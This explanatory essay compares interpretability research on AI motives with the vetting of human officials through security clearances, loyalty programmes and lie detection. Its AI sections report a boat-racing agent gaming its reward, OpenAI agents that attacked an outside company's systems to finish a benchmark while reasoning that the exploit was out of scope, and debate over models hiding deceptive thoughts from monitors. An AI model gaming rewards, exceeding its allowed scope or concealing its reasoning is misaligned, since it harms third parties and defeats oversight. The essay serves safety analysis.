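# Interpretability as a check on the motives of AI delegates, compared with the vetting of human officials

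## What does it mean to check a delegate's motives?

A delegate is a person or an AI system that has authority to act for others without their step-by-step control. Judges, central bankers and intelligence officers are delegates, and so is an AI agent that works overnight with access to a company's accounts. Economists and lawyers call the party that hands over the authority the principal, and the party that receives it the agent. They have spent decades studying what goes wrong between the two. Most problems arise because the agent knows things the principal doesn't and may want different things.

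A motive is the aim that explains an agent's choices and predicts what it would do in other circumstances. People who appoint officials have always had to guess at motives from the outside. An AI system seems different because researchers can record its whole computation. How useful that difference is depends partly on why anyone would need to know a delegate's motives.

### When rules and review run out

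The question of motives hardly comes up with most delegates. A shop owner doesn't need to know a cashier's deepest aims if somebody counts the till every evening. Rules cover the cases their writers foresaw, and review catches most cheating.

But rules have gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, start from contract theory's idea of a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent's incentives perfectly with the principal's goals, but it is routinely impossible to write. People can't imagine every situation, courts can't verify some of the relevant facts, and drafting costs money. Even a contract that looks complete has gaps. An order for 100 pounds of peas for delivery next Tuesday doesn't cover a hurricane that wipes out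 the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

The same paper applies the argument to AI, where the reward function (the score that training pushes a system to maximise) serves as the contract. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by spinning in circles around the targets, and it never finished the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about language models, which have far too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right reward for each.

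Review can make up for some of this. Where it can't, the outcome depends on what the delegate wants. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) shows this with a simple model in which an official makes one decision in each of two periods. With probability π she wants what the public would want if it were fully informed, and otherwise she wants the opposite. An official who never faces re-election, called a "judge" in the model, takes the action she prefers both times. The public gains one unit from each right decision, so its expected gain is 2π. If π is 0.7, the public gets 1.4 right decisions out of two on average, and under that arrangement the only way to do better is to find better people or to get better at telling them apart.

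Now suppose that she does face re-election and badly wants to keep her job. If the voters are likely enough to find out in time whether her first decision was right, she makes the right one whatever her private aims are. Her motives start to matter again in the second period, when she has no further election to face. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that the model is extremely simple, but it seems safe to conclude that motives matter most where results come to light late or never, and where removal is difficult. Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, reaches a similar conclusion from political science, that choosing people who already have the right goals and monitoring them lightly is efficient when they face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and have to act flexibly.

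Judges are the classic case. In *The Federalist 78* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended permanent tenure for American federal judges, arguing that periodic reappointment would tempt them to please whoever reappointed them. He answered the objection that such judges might "exercise will instead of judgment" by saying that, if it proved anything, it would prove that there should be no separate judges at all. That is a fair answer, but it leaves the public depending on the judge's character.

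Central bankers have long terms for a related reason, so that they can resist pressure from politicians facing an election. Their case also shows that the right motives for a delegate can differ from the public's own. Maskin and Tirole point to a line of research, going back to Kenneth Rogoff in 1985, on the benefits of central bankers whose preferences differ from the electorate's. Secrecy insulates intelligence officers, whose superiors can dismiss them at any time but see little of what they do.

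At least one AI developer, Anthropic, has deliberately moved its systems towards the judge's end of the scale. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have, the company grants that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. Otherwise, it generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgment, because rules often fail to anticipate the situation at hand, and it accepts some loss of predictability and "evaluability" in return. An outsider therefore has fewer rules to check the model's behaviour against, and has to care more about whether the model acquired the intended values.

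### What a motive is not

An intention is what an agent wills to do, and a motive is what makes him will it. Mill draws this distinction in a footnote to *Utilitarianism*, replying to a critic's story about a tyrant who pulls his enemy out of the sea only to torture him afterwards. Mill says the tyrant's intention differs from a kind rescuer's because the tyrant's rescue is the first step of a far worse act. He holds that a motive that leaves the act unchanged doesn't affect whether the act is right, but it greatly affects what we should think of the person, especially if it reveals a "bent of character" from which useful or hurtful actions are likely to follow.

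That last part matters most to a principal, who has to live with the delegate's later acts too. Mill thought of a motive as a feeling. The definition at the start of this section requires only an aim, so we can apply it to an AI system without deciding whether the system feels anything. It is also a little wider than Mill's, and would count the tyrant's plan to torture his enemy as his motive for the rescue.

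Competence is separate from motives. Hamilton thought few people had enough legal skill to be judges, and fewer still combined that skill with integrity. A central banker with good motives can still fail at the job by misreading the inflation figures and raising interest rates a year late.

One false statement doesn't establish a person's motives. An intelligence officer may lie about her name every working day and still be loyal, and years of telling her employers the truth wouldn't prove that she is. Language models often make up answers in a confident tone, which researchers call hallucination. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that humanity should back off from building superhuman AI, note in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, a page on their book's website, that no engineer is close to knowing exactly which mechanisms cause it. A made-up answer is, by itself, poor evidence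 that the model is trying to mislead anyone.

### One good record, three officials

Kant's famous example of two shopkeepers shows the basic difficulty of checking motives. In the philosopher David Velleman's retelling, one shopkeeper gives correct change because he wants to attract more customers. The other would rather cheat but gives correct change solely because cheating is forbidden. A customer can't tell their motives apart by counting her change.

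With officials, the stakes are higher and there are more possible motives. An intelligence officer may have spent ten years filing accurate, punctual reports and locking her safe every night. She may be loyal. She may be a careerist in an office where careful work gets people promoted. Or she may be working for a foreign service that has told her to do nothing for now except rise. Her record fits all three possibilities equally well. Unlike a loyal officer, a careerist would write a flattering report if a superior wanted one, and a spy would copy a sufficiently valuable file, but neither occasion has come up. Another ten years of the same would not help much, since a spy who is waiting has as much reason as anyone to keep her record clean.

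In Maskin and Tirole's model, a version of the careerist appears as an official who cares more about staying in office than about the decision in front of her. She does whatever is popular if the voters won't learn in time whether she decided rightly. The voters then learn nothing from her decision about whether she shares their aims. If they thought this 70% likely before, they still do afterwards.

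Conduct is more informative when officials act on their own preferences, but perhaps less than one would hope. Suppose, for illustration, that the popular action is right 60% of the time and that voters start out 70% confident in an official. By Bayes' rule, which the model uses, a popular decision raises their confidence to about 78%, and an unpopular one lowers it to about 61%. One honest decision therefore moves the estimate by less than ten points, and when the decision is unpopular, voters may lose confidence in an official who was right.

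### Conduct, testimony and internals

There are three sources of evidence about a delegate's motives: what it does (conduct), what it says about itself (testimony), and what others can measure inside it (internals).

Vetting a human official relies almost entirely on the first two sources. Governments that grant security clearances look at how people have behaved and ask them questions. Measurements from inside the body, such as pulse rate, reveal little about a person's aims. The third source, internal measurement, is much richer for AI systems, at least in quantity, because of how language models work.

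A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple mathematical operations on strings of numbers that stand for words. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains in plain terms how developers make one. The model's behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that describe the connections inside the network. A large model has billions or trillions of them. Nobody knows how to choose good values by hand, so developers start with random ones and have the network predict the next word in a huge amount of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This process, called training, repeats trillions of times. In *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares it to growing something.

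Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text, so they change from one text to the next, while the weights stay the same. A single unit in a network might receive the numbers 2 and 3, multiply them by weights of 0.5 and −1, and add the results to get −2. Under a common rule that replaces negative totals with zero, the unit then passes on 0 as its activation. A large model does an enormous number of these calculations for every word it produces.

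White-box access is access to a model's weights and activations. Black-box access, which ordinary chatbot users have, only allows someone to send the model inputs and read its outputs. The term "white-box" can mislead because it suggests that anyone with this access can also see how the model works.

Many recent models also produce a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. This evidence is awkward to classify, but it belongs with testimony, because the model wrote the text and a reader needs no access to activations to see it. It is closer to an official's working notes than to her answers at an interview. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had a benchmark to solve attacked an outside company's systems instead. Investigators later read one agent's reasoning, which VandeHei and Allen quote. The agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but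 that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same, so "We should continue." Yudkowsky and Soares warn that such logs can mislead and leave ample room for a system to hide thoughts elsewhere. Google DeepMind, one of the large AI developers, describes its internal tools as a way to look for "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state", which presumes that the two can differ.

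### The claim under test

The claim is that researchers should be able to check an AI system's motives in a way that nobody can check a person's, because they can record every number in the system.

Some AI researchers think that examining a model's internals could reveal its motives. In a 2025 news report carried by SpaceDaily, Crovella, a Boston University researcher, said that unlike the human brain, these models come with "the equivalent of every neuron instrumented". In the same report, Anh Nguyen of Auburn University agreed that interpretability, which is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation, could reliably detect harmful intentions by 2027. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a handful of AI lab leaders have made a stronger argument to them in conversation. These leaders argued that an AI planning to deceive its operators has to think at least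 once that deception would be useful, and that the operators could catch this thought when it occurred because they have full access to the AI's "brain".

Anyone with white-box access can record the model's computation. It is also plausible that the deceptive thought occurs somewhere in that computation, at least when the deception is planned. A model that misleads out of something more like habit might never represent the plan at all. But the argument also assumes that somebody would recognise the thought on seeing it. In the example above, an observer can record that the unit output a 0, but can't tell from that value whether the unit tracks French grammar, the user's mood or the chance of being caught.

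Quanta Magazine compares the data available on a model to a perfect map of a person's brain plus an electrode on every neuron, and says that the data still don't explain the model or let anyone predict how it will respond to a new prompt. This is a serious gap when checking motives, because a motive should predict behaviour in new circumstances. A recording covers only the run in which it was made. If the waiting spy were a machine, ten years of recorded activations would include no run involving the valuable file.

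Besides recording a model's activity, researchers can change individual weights, or copy activations from one prompt into the model's processing of another, and see how the output changes. A spymaster cannot run such experiments on an officer. The results have been useful, but they also give reasons for caution. Researchers may have strong evidence that a model stores a fact in one place and then find that they can alter it by editing somewhere else, so locating an apparent goal would not show that it is stored only there. Models sometimes use different procedures for slight variations of the same task, which means a finding from one case may not hold in a similar one. When researchers switch off one component, others sometimes take over its job. An investigator who disabled a suspected part and saw no change in behaviour therefore could not conclude that the part had been doing nothing.

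*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another page from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, goes further, claiming that neuroscientists understand human brains better than AI researchers understand AIs, even though neuroscientists cannot read out every neuron. The page offers no measurement for this, and it is hard to say what would count as one. The comparison does at least distinguish access from understanding, which the claim under test conflates, since neuroscience has made progress with far worse access. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more moderate. It says that having the weights is a reason for hope and that studying an artificial network has significant advantages over studying a biological one, but that there is a "huge gap" between having the weights and knowing what goes on in them, which research is closing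 slowly.

Researchers disagree about how slowly the field is advancing. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that it was well ahead of where it had been five years before. In a September 2026 post quoted by VandeHei and Allen, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that auditing models was "starting to get really hard". He named interpretability among the new techniques that auditors would need in order to keep up.

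## How do governments judge an official's loyalty from conduct?

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information. In the United States, the process of granting one is the closest the government comes to routinely checking officials' motives, and it relies mostly on what people have done.

Governments examine an official's past conduct to predict what the official will do next. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the Supreme Court called a clearance decision an attempt to predict whether someone might compromise secrets "under compulsion of circumstances or for other reasons". That covers more than loyalty, since a patriotic official is still a bad risk if they talk too freely when drunk or if a foreign state could threaten their family.

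### From questionnaire to decision

Applicants start by filling out a long questionnaire, which for many years was Standard Form 86. That form covers roughly ten years of addresses and jobs, as well as foreign relatives, travel, debts, arrests, drug use and any part in attempts to overthrow the government. Officials have since issued a consolidated questionnaire, according to the government's *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025). The answers are the applicant's own account, but investigators can check many of them against records, and knowingly lying on the form is a crime.

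The background investigation comes next. Investigators search police, court and credit records and, for the most sensitive jobs, interview the applicant, former supervisors, neighbours and friends. Some agencies add a polygraph. How deep the investigation goes depends on the job's tier, and the government is still moving from five tiers to three, according to GAO, the audit office that works for Congress. The work is slow, and GAO found that average waits for a first Top Secret clearance grew between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

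Trained officials called adjudicators then compare the file with the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD 4. Its thirteen guidelines cover:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference;
- sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions;
- crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology.

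Each guideline lists facts that could disqualify someone and facts that could ease the concern. Adjudicators must weigh them all together, which the directive calls the "whole-person concept". They consider how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was, why they did it and whether they are likely to do it again. One serious problem can be enough for a refusal, and so can several smaller ones together. There are no points or weights. The directive calls the result "an overall common sense judgment", so two careful adjudicators could presumably read the same file and disagree.

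Adjudicators may grant a clearance only if doing so is clearly consistent with the interests of the United States, and they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. They therefore treat a mistaken approval as worse than a mistaken refusal.

The directive states, "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." Adjudicators can look for indicators such as support for sabotage or terrorism, or sympathy with people who commit such acts. If they find none, they may have ruled out disloyal people who are careless or impulsive, but not a patient spy.

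The President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and other federal judges appointed by the President are exempt from the process. Judges with permanent tenure can therefore see classified material without anyone adjudicating their loyalty this way.

An applicant who is denied a clearance can usually appeal within the executive branch. Under Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, the agency must give written reasons, as detailed as national security permits. The applicant can bring a lawyer, reply in writing and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. Courts offer much less recourse, because the Supreme Court held in *Egan* that an outside body without the relevant expertise cannot reasonably review the substance of the agency's prediction.

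Agencies used to reinvestigate officials about every five years for a Top Secret clearance and every ten for Secret. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform begun in 2018, replaces these periodic investigations with continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records alert an agency when something changes. The whole national security workforce was enrolled by January 2025. Agencies should now learn of an arrest or a bankruptcy sooner.

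It is harder to tell whether continuous vetting catches disloyal people. Users surveyed by GAO credited it with reducing risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Report Says Trusted Workforce 2.0 Caused Enhancements, Challenges*, but their impressions are weak evidence. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that GAO also found the intelligence director's office had not assessed the performance of continuous evaluation, a forerunner of the current system. GAO had recommended performance measures in 2017.

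### Inferring risk from debts and relatives

The guideline on finances shows how adjudicators use facts about an applicant's life to predict his conduct. An applicant who doesn't pay his debts may lack self-control or ignore rules, and might treat the rules on secrets the same way. Debt may also leave him needing money, which foreign intelligence services can supply. Wealth he can't explain counts against him too, because it may have come from selling secrets.

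The applicant can answer the concern by showing that he lost his job, went through a divorce or faced a medical emergency, and acted responsibly afterwards. That is a good answer to the worry about his character but a weaker one to the worry about temptation, since a man with a huge hospital bill needs money even if he is blameless.

Foreign influence can be a concern even when an official does not prefer another country. Suppose an analyst's brother runs a shop in a country known to target Americans for secrets. Its intelligence service could threaten him or offer to help him, and she would then have to choose between him and her job. An adjudicator would look at how close they are, where he lives, what he does, and whether she reported their contact when the rules required it.

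Her loyalties in the United States can ease this concern if they are so deep and longstanding that she can be expected to choose the American side. But whether she would is what the adjudicator is trying to find out, so in practice he has to rely on what he can see, such as how long she has lived in the country and whether her children and house are there.

Both chains of reasoning are plausible, but most people with debts or foreign relatives never betray anything, and the directive contains no figures for how much either fact raises the risk. Both also deal mainly with pressure and reliability, so they do little to identify someone who has no debts or relatives abroad and spies out of conviction.

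### The loyalty programmes of 1947 and 1953

The American government once tried to judge loyalty more directly. In March 1947, President Truman's Executive Order 9835 required a loyalty check on everyone who held or applied for a civilian job in the executive branch. Loyalty boards in each department heard doubtful cases, and a central Loyalty Review Board heard appeals.

The order allowed dismissal on "reasonable grounds" for believing that the person was disloyal. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard to a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty. If a board thought there was one chance in five that a clerk was disloyal, he would probably have kept his job under the first rule and lost it under the second. Boards reopened cases they had already settled. The diplomat John Stewart Service, whom the State Department's own board had repeatedly cleared, lost his job in December 1951 after the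 Loyalty Review Board found a reasonable doubt.

Much of the evidence concerned associations. Boards could consider membership in, or "sympathetic association" with, any organisation that the Attorney General had listed as communist, fascist, totalitarian or subversive. They inferred that people share the aims of the groups they join, which is much more plausible for a spy ring than for a relief committee or a tenants' league that communists also supported.

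This evidence was hard to test because the FBI could withhold an informant's name even from the board deciding the case. Dorothy Bailey, who trained staff at the US Employment Service, lost her job because unnamed informants had reported that she was a communist. She denied it under oath and produced witnesses in her favour. None of her accusers testified, and the board did not know who they were, so it couldn't tell whether they were eyewitnesses or people with a grudge.

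In *Bailey v. Richardson* (1950), a federal appeals court upheld Bailey's dismissal, reasoning that the Constitution gave her no right to a trial-type hearing over a government job. It struck down an accompanying three-year ban on federal employment. The Supreme Court split four to four in 1951, which left the ruling in place. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Court held that neither Congress nor the President had authorised the Defense Department to revoke a contractor's clearance without letting him confront his accusers.

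By mid-1952 the programme's officials had checked more than four million employees and applicants, and its boards had dismissed or turned away only a few hundred as disloyal. Thousands more resigned or withdrew while their cases were open, some no doubt for unrelated reasons. A common estimate for 1947 to 1956, which includes the programme that followed, is about 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations.

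Seth Richardson, who chaired the Loyalty Review Board, told a Senate subcommittee in 1950 that the loyalty programme had not found a single case of espionage. Soviet agents had worked in the government, but many had left by 1947. Judith Coplon, an analyst at the Justice Department, remained until the FBI arrested her in 1949, after Army codebreakers reading Soviet cables found traces of an agent who matched her. The programme may still have frightened some spies away.

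In April 1953 President Eisenhower replaced Truman's order with Executive Order 10450. It changed the standard from loyalty to security and introduced the requirement that a person's employment be "clearly consistent" with national security, wording still used in SEAD 4. The new grounds for dismissal included heavy drinking and "sexual perversion", and agencies used the latter to dismiss thousands of gay and lesbian employees. Officials argued that these employees were open to blackmail. In 1957 a Navy board reported that it had found no sound data to support the belief that they were a greater security risk. Today's guidelines forbid any adverse inference based solely on sexual orientation.

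J. Robert Oppenheimer's case shows how much the verdict could depend on who was judging and when. He had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. His wife, his brother and several friends had been communists, and in 1943 he had given Army security officers a false account of an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. The Atomic Energy Commission reviewed his file in 1947 and let him keep his clearance.

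By late 1953 most of the facts about his past were the same as in 1947, but he had since opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb and made powerful enemies. The commission suspended his clearance. After a hearing in the spring of 1954, a three-member board found him loyal and discreet with secrets but voted two to one against him. The commission agreed, four to one, citing "fundamental defects" in his character as well as his associations.

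In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision against J. Robert Oppenheimer because the commission had broken its own rules. She was judging mainly whether the process had been fair. No later discovery proved wrong the commission's prediction that he was a security risk, and it is hard to imagine one that could, since the commission had removed the access he would have needed to betray secrets.

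### Ames, Hanssen and Montes

Three of the most damaging spies in American history kept their clearances for years while they worked for other countries.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, which led to the deaths of at least ten CIA sources. On a salary of less than $70,000, he bought a $540,000 house in cash and drove a Jaguar. The guidelines now warn about this kind of "unexplained affluence." A colleague reported his spending in 1989, but Ames said the money came from his wife's family in Colombia, and a CIA inquiry there seemed to support his story. He also passed two polygraphs. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 1994 review, his superiors knew that he drank heavily and was careless about security, yet he kept getting access to the agency's most sensitive operations. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

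FBI agent Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow, with interruptions, from 1979 to 2001. He was a churchgoing anti-communist with a large family. The Justice Department's Inspector General found in 2003 that the bureau had reinvestigated his background only once in 25 years. After the FBI became convinced there was a mole, it spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. It identified Hanssen after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for material from the KGB's file on the mole.

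Lack of effort may explain the failures in these two cases, since a better-run agency might have acted years earlier on the warning signs in Ames's finances. The case of Ana Montes is harder to explain that way. Cuban intelligence recruited her before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she rose to be its leading analyst on Cuba. She spied because she opposed American policy in Latin America, so she took no pay from Havana beyond some expenses. She memorised documents at work and typed them up at home. Her sister and brother both worked for the FBI. A colleague raised suspicions about her in 1996, but an agency investigator interviewed her and closed the matter. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, after separate intelligence about an unidentified Cuban agent had led investigators back to her.

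Montes's motives gave her strong reason to be an excellent analyst, because good work made her more useful to Cuba. The Defense Department's Inspector General reviewed the case in 2005 and recommended improvements to vetting, but it is difficult to say what in the evidence adjudicators normally see should have disqualified her.

### Why nobody knows the error rate

A system that clears millions of people will sometimes be wrong, so three famous failures don't show that vetting works badly. To know how often it fails, we would need the share of disloyal people it clears and the share of loyal people it refuses, and neither is available.

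Arrest records give a minimum for the number of disloyal people who passed vetting, but no maximum. If the authorities catch ten spies in a decade, all of whom had passed vetting, the record is the same whether those ten were the only ones or another ninety are still at work or have retired undetected.

Spies who get caught are a misleading sample of all spies. Aldrich Ames went undetected for almost nine years, Ana Montes for sixteen and Robert Hanssen for more than twenty-one, an average of about fifteen. That average leaves out spies who have never been found. If the most careful spies avoid detection longest, studying only those who were caught will make spies seem less careful than they are.

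An applicant whom an agency turns down never sees the secrets, so nobody learns whether she would have kept them, or how many of the people refused would have served faithfully. Researchers who study bail have part of this problem, because they can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But they can see whether a released defendant turns up in court, while an agency can't easily tell whether an employee it cleared is loyal, because a successful spy looks like a good employee.

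A government could, in theory, clear a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and watch them. But no government is likely to hand out real secrets for this purpose, and even then some betrayals could go undetected. Staged temptations, such as an undercover agent offering cash, have a known right answer, but they measure only how someone responds to that particular offer, which Montes would probably have reported.

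Agencies can measure how long a clearance takes, how many alerts a database produces and how often two adjudicators agree. These measures are useful, but two adjudicators can agree and both be wrong. An agency that resolves all doubt against the applicant could also reduce its failures simply by refusing more people, without getting any better at distinguishing loyal applicants from disloyal ones.

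### How courts infer an official's purpose

Courts also have to work out officials' motives, usually to find out why a past decision was made. This task is narrower than predicting someone's loyalty, and courts have more evidence for it.

The leading American case is *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A Chicago suburb refused to rezone land for a developer who wanted to build racially integrated housing for people on low and moderate incomes. The Supreme Court held that a heavier effect on one race was not normally enough to make such a refusal unconstitutional. The developer had to prove that race was a motivating factor, though not necessarily the only one.

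The Court listed circumstantial evidence that judges could use, including the effect of the decision, its historical background and the sequence of events that led to it. Judges could also ask whether the officials had departed from their usual procedure or made a decision that went against the factors they normally thought important. They could read minutes, reports and statements from the time. Officials might occasionally have to testify, although legal privileges often prevent it. If this evidence showed that a forbidden purpose had played a part, the village could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without that purpose.

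The developer lost because the land had been zoned for single-family houses since 1959, and the village had applied its zoning policy to other applicants and followed its normal procedure. The method can work because an institution has usual ways of doing things, and a sudden departure from them calls for an explanation. It works less well on an official like Montes, whose behaviour showed no such departure.

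### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the security clearances of several people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Mark Zaid, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). Zaid, a lawyer for national security whistleblowers, had held a clearance for more than two decades. One of his clients had made the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Zaid sued, claiming retaliation.

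In a preliminary ruling in December 2025, Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sided with Zaid. The legal test for retaliation differs from the one in *Arlington Heights*, but the evidence was similar. Trump had called Zaid a "sleazeball" and linked his anger to the whistleblower case. News of the plan to revoke Zaid's clearance came four days after he sued the government on behalf of FBI employees. The agencies had skipped their usual individual assessment. The government suggested it might have acted to protect classified information, but Ali found this not credible, partly because the President's memorandum never mentioned that concern. He concluded that Zaid's legal work was the sole reason for the revocation. Newsday reported that Ali's order left the government free to revoke the clearance for independent reasons through its normal process.

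The government's main argument is that clearance decisions belong to the executive branch and that, under *Egan*, courts can't review them. At the appeal hearing in May 2026, a judge asked whether a Democratic president could revoke the clearance of every lawyer who represented Republicans. The government's lawyer agreed that no court could review that decision, and named impeachment, elections and new legislation as the remedies, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reported that he took the same position on a revocation for refusing to pay a $1 million bribe.

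Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, told the judges that Zaid had received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal, according to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*. In a related case about law firms, Paul Clement argued that Trump had sidestepped the executive branch's usual 13-step analysis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). Both sides accept that judges may not decide whether Zaid can be trusted with secrets, but they disagree about whether judges may ask what the President was trying to do.

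After Trump ordered agencies to end their diversity programmes, the CIA and the intelligence director's office moved to dismiss officers on temporary assignment to that work. The agencies argued that their directors have broad discretion to dismiss staff. The officers didn't dispute this, but said that the agencies' own regulations entitled them to seek reassignment and to appeal. A federal appeals court agreed with the officers on this narrower point in July 2026, according to Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*. The court didn't need to settle anyone's motives to decide the case.

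Judges who examine officials' motives can reach opposite conclusions. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, after the company refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic said officials were punishing it for its views on AI safety. The Pentagon said the company's restrictions could make military operations fail. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The two laws differ, so the rulings may not strictly contradict each other. Still, both courts were judging the motives of the same officials in the same dispute, and much of the officials' conduct was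 public.

In May 2025 the US Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, introduced essay questions for most federal job applicants, including one that asked how they would help advance the President's executive orders and policy priorities. Federal employees' unions sued that November, calling that question a political loyalty test that violates freedom of speech. The administration denied that it was a political test and said applicants could leave it blank. Whatever the courts decide, the answers are poor evidence of loyalty, because an applicant who only wants the salary can easily see what to write.

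## How well can testimony and lie detectors reveal an official's motives?

The most direct way to learn an official's motives is to ask. American officials answer questions about themselves on clearance forms, in interviews and, if the President nominates them to a senior post, under oath before a Senate committee. The government then has to decide whether to believe their answers.

Motives are hard to verify by questioning. An investigator can check travel records if an applicant claims that he has never visited Moscow, but has no comparable way to check his claim that he wants the job in order to serve his country. The applicant could also be sincerely wrong about his own motives. Nominees can also decline to answer. At her Supreme Court confirmation hearing in 1993, Ruth Bader Ginsburg offered "no hints, no forecasts, no previews" of how she would rule, and later nominees have done the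 same. This is reasonable, since judges shouldn't promise their votes in advance, but it leaves senators unsure how a nominee would rule.

Even a perfect lie detector would only show whether a speaker believes what she is saying. Ana Montes, the Cuban spy at the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the court at her sentencing that she had felt obliged to help Cuba defend itself. If someone had asked her whether she wanted to hurt Americans, she might truthfully have said no.

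### Judging by watching and listening

People are only slightly better than chance at spotting lies by watching and listening. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 papers and other documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 short statements, each from a different stranger, and usually half were lies. The judges had no special training or equipment and no chance to check the statements.

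People judging whether statements were true or false were right 54% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. When they called a statement a lie, they were right about 55% of the time. On these figures, an interviewer who starts out undecided and becomes convinced that an applicant is lying should put the chance of a lie only a little above even.

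Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies much. The studies included 2,842 people whose work should have made them good at it, such as police officers, judges and job interviewers. Where Bond and DePaulo could compare these experts with other people judging the same statements, the experts did no better. The two researchers later looked for unusually gifted individuals. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best scored about 75%, but luck alone could have produced a score that high among so many participants. An agency probably can't solve the problem by finding better interviewers.

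In experiments, lies were slightly harder to detect when the liar had time to prepare, and nominees rehearse for weeks before confirmation hearings. Across the studies, people with a strong reason to want to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying, so a nervous nominee who is telling the truth may look dishonest. People judging honesty did worst with silent video, and did about as well with a transcript as with video and sound. A senator might therefore judge a nominee's honesty about as well by reading the transcript as by attending the hearing, although American courts instruct jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand".

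### What better questioning adds

These experiments leave out most of what a real investigator would use. Bond and DePaulo point out that their judges had to decide on the spot and knew nothing about who stood to gain from lying. Outside the laboratory, people who have caught someone in a lie usually say they found out days, weeks or months later, with the help of physical evidence or a third party.

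Communication researcher Timothy Levine claims that useful context can raise lie-detection accuracy to as much as 75%, according to Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015). In one 2001 study, students reached 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus. Levine also argues that the standard experiment is unrealistic because it makes the person judging honesty a passive observer (Jarrett, *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, 2014). Real interrogators ask strategically chosen questions.

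Levine's team had experienced interrogators question volunteers who had played a trivia game for money and had been given a chance to cheat. The interrogators correctly classified nearly all of them as honest or deceptive. Aldert Vrij's team dismissed the result as an artefact of the method. In *Accurate expert deception detection*, Levine and Blair (2018) replied that high accuracy is possible when an interrogator can compare what people say with what he knows of the situation and can actively seek an honest confession.

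That seems plausible for a student who cheated at a quiz and has little reason to hold out. It is less encouraging for vetting, because the interviewer often doesn't know whether anything has happened, and a committed spy faces decades in prison if she confesses. The investigator who interviewed Montes in 1996 could ask her anything, but he still closed the matter.

Teaching interviewers to look for telltale signs is not a promising alternative. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, doubts that such cues can show whether a particular statement is true. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) reports an experiment with 246 people in which those with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues gave slightly better ratings to truthful statements, but their beliefs made no such difference to their ratings of lies.

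### How a polygraph works

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while someone answers yes-or-no questions. An examiner then infers from the charts whether the person was lying.

The most common method is the comparison question test. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* gives the example of a robbery suspect. The examiner asks a relevant question ("Did you rob the Mart last night?"), a comparison question ("Did you ever take something that did not belong to you?") and some neutral questions. Almost everybody has taken something, so an innocent suspect who denies it should worry more about the comparison question than about the robbery. A guilty suspect should worry more about the robbery. The examiner therefore judges the suspect deceptive if the relevant question produces the stronger reaction.

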